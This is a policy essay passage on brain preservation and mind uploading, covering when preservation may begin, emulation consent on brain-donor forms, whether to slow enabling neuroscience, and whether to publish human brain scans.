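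The hardest decisions are about when to die. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, know of no country where a team may begin preservation before a professional has declared the patient legally dead. Even a few minutes' delay can damage the brain. In the doctors' survey, 44 percent thought it should be legal to begin earlier for patients who have chosen assisted dying and already lost consciousness, while 29 percent thought it shouldn't. People with Alzheimer's disease face a crueller problem, because the longer they live, the less of them there may be left to preserve.

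Suppose that dying three months early would raise a patient's chance of revival from 1 to 3 percent. On average, the patient would gain only if the revived life were worth more than 12.5 years of the kind of life given up (0.25/0.02). Some people might reasonably accept that trade and others refuse it, but a company paid for the preservation shouldn't advise them. Regulators could already require an independent adviser, a written estimate of the odds with its source, and a fund that pays for storage if the company fails. These rules would be useful now, whenever uploading arrives and even if it never does, because patients have to decide before better evidence is available.

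### Brains that donors leave to research

In 2018 Nectome preserved the brain of a woman who had died a couple of hours earlier. According to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, a company that arranges body donations to science had supplied the corpse. Nectome was having the brain sliced into thin sheets and imaged with an electron microscope. People who leave their bodies to science usually expect to help medical students or research into disease. Probably few have considered whether they would mind someone trying to run a copy of them.

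Lifeboat Foundation's *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal’s brain preserved* quotes Borys Wróbel of Nectome, who says that the company's paying customers "would need to donate their brain and body for scientific research", although the company intends to keep them indefinitely in the hope of reconstructing them. These two purposes could conflict, because a researcher might learn most by cutting up the brain, while the customer would want it kept whole until someone knew how to read it.

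Brain banks and donation companies could deal with much of this by asking on their consent forms whether anyone may use the tissue or its images to build an emulation that might have the donor's memories. Waiting is a mistake because nobody can ask donors after they die. Medicine made this mistake in 1951, when doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks without her consent. Laboratories around the world still grow those cells. When scientists published the cells' genome in 2013, more than sixty years after she died, her family had to negotiate over who could see it.

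One objection to asking donors about emulation is that nobody can give informed consent to something so unfamiliar. That is a good reason to treat a blank or doubtful answer as a refusal. Some donors who would have welcomed emulation would then miss out, but a new question on the consent form would at least let most of them say they want it. The question is needed even if uploading is far off, because the longer it takes to arrive, the more donors will have died without anyone asking them.

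### Speeding or slowing the enabling research

*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, in Scientific American, warns that fast, easily copied uploads could displace ordinary humans and might not even be conscious. The essay puts off the question of whether to upload anyone, because the technology is probably decades or centuries away. But it treats whether to speed up or slow down the neuroscience and imaging research that uploading needs as a current decision. It sees a case for holding back until people understand the risks better, but says the research's near-term benefits to medicine and many other fields probably outweigh the risks.

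A general slowdown would do more harm than good at present. Delaying any of the necessary technologies except the slowest would not delay uploading. If scanning will be ready in 2045 and the neuroscience in 2069, delaying better microscopes until 2050 would leave the date of uploading at 2069 and deprive patients of five years of better brain research. Slowing neuroscience itself would delay uploading, but it would harm medicine even more.

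A narrower restriction makes more sense. Funders could decline to pay for a scan of a whole human brain until researchers have emulated a mouse brain. Research on disease would lose little, since it can use animals and small samples of human tissue. If a breakthrough in neuroscience came suddenly, people would still have time to prepare, because a human scan takes years. The policy would disappoint brain-preservation customers who hope for an early upload, but their brains could stay preserved in the meantime.

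Scientists also have to decide how much to publish. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open research and free software. Openness has worked well for fly research, where anyone can download the connectomes. Publishing a detailed scan of a person is different, because nobody can withdraw the scan afterwards and a stranger might one day be able to run it.

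The decision about who may scan a whole human brain and who may keep the file depends more on the date of the first upload than any other decision that comes before it. A funder who expects human uploading around 2125 has little reason to restrict anything today, but one who thinks it could happen in the 2040s needs to settle both questions fairly soon.
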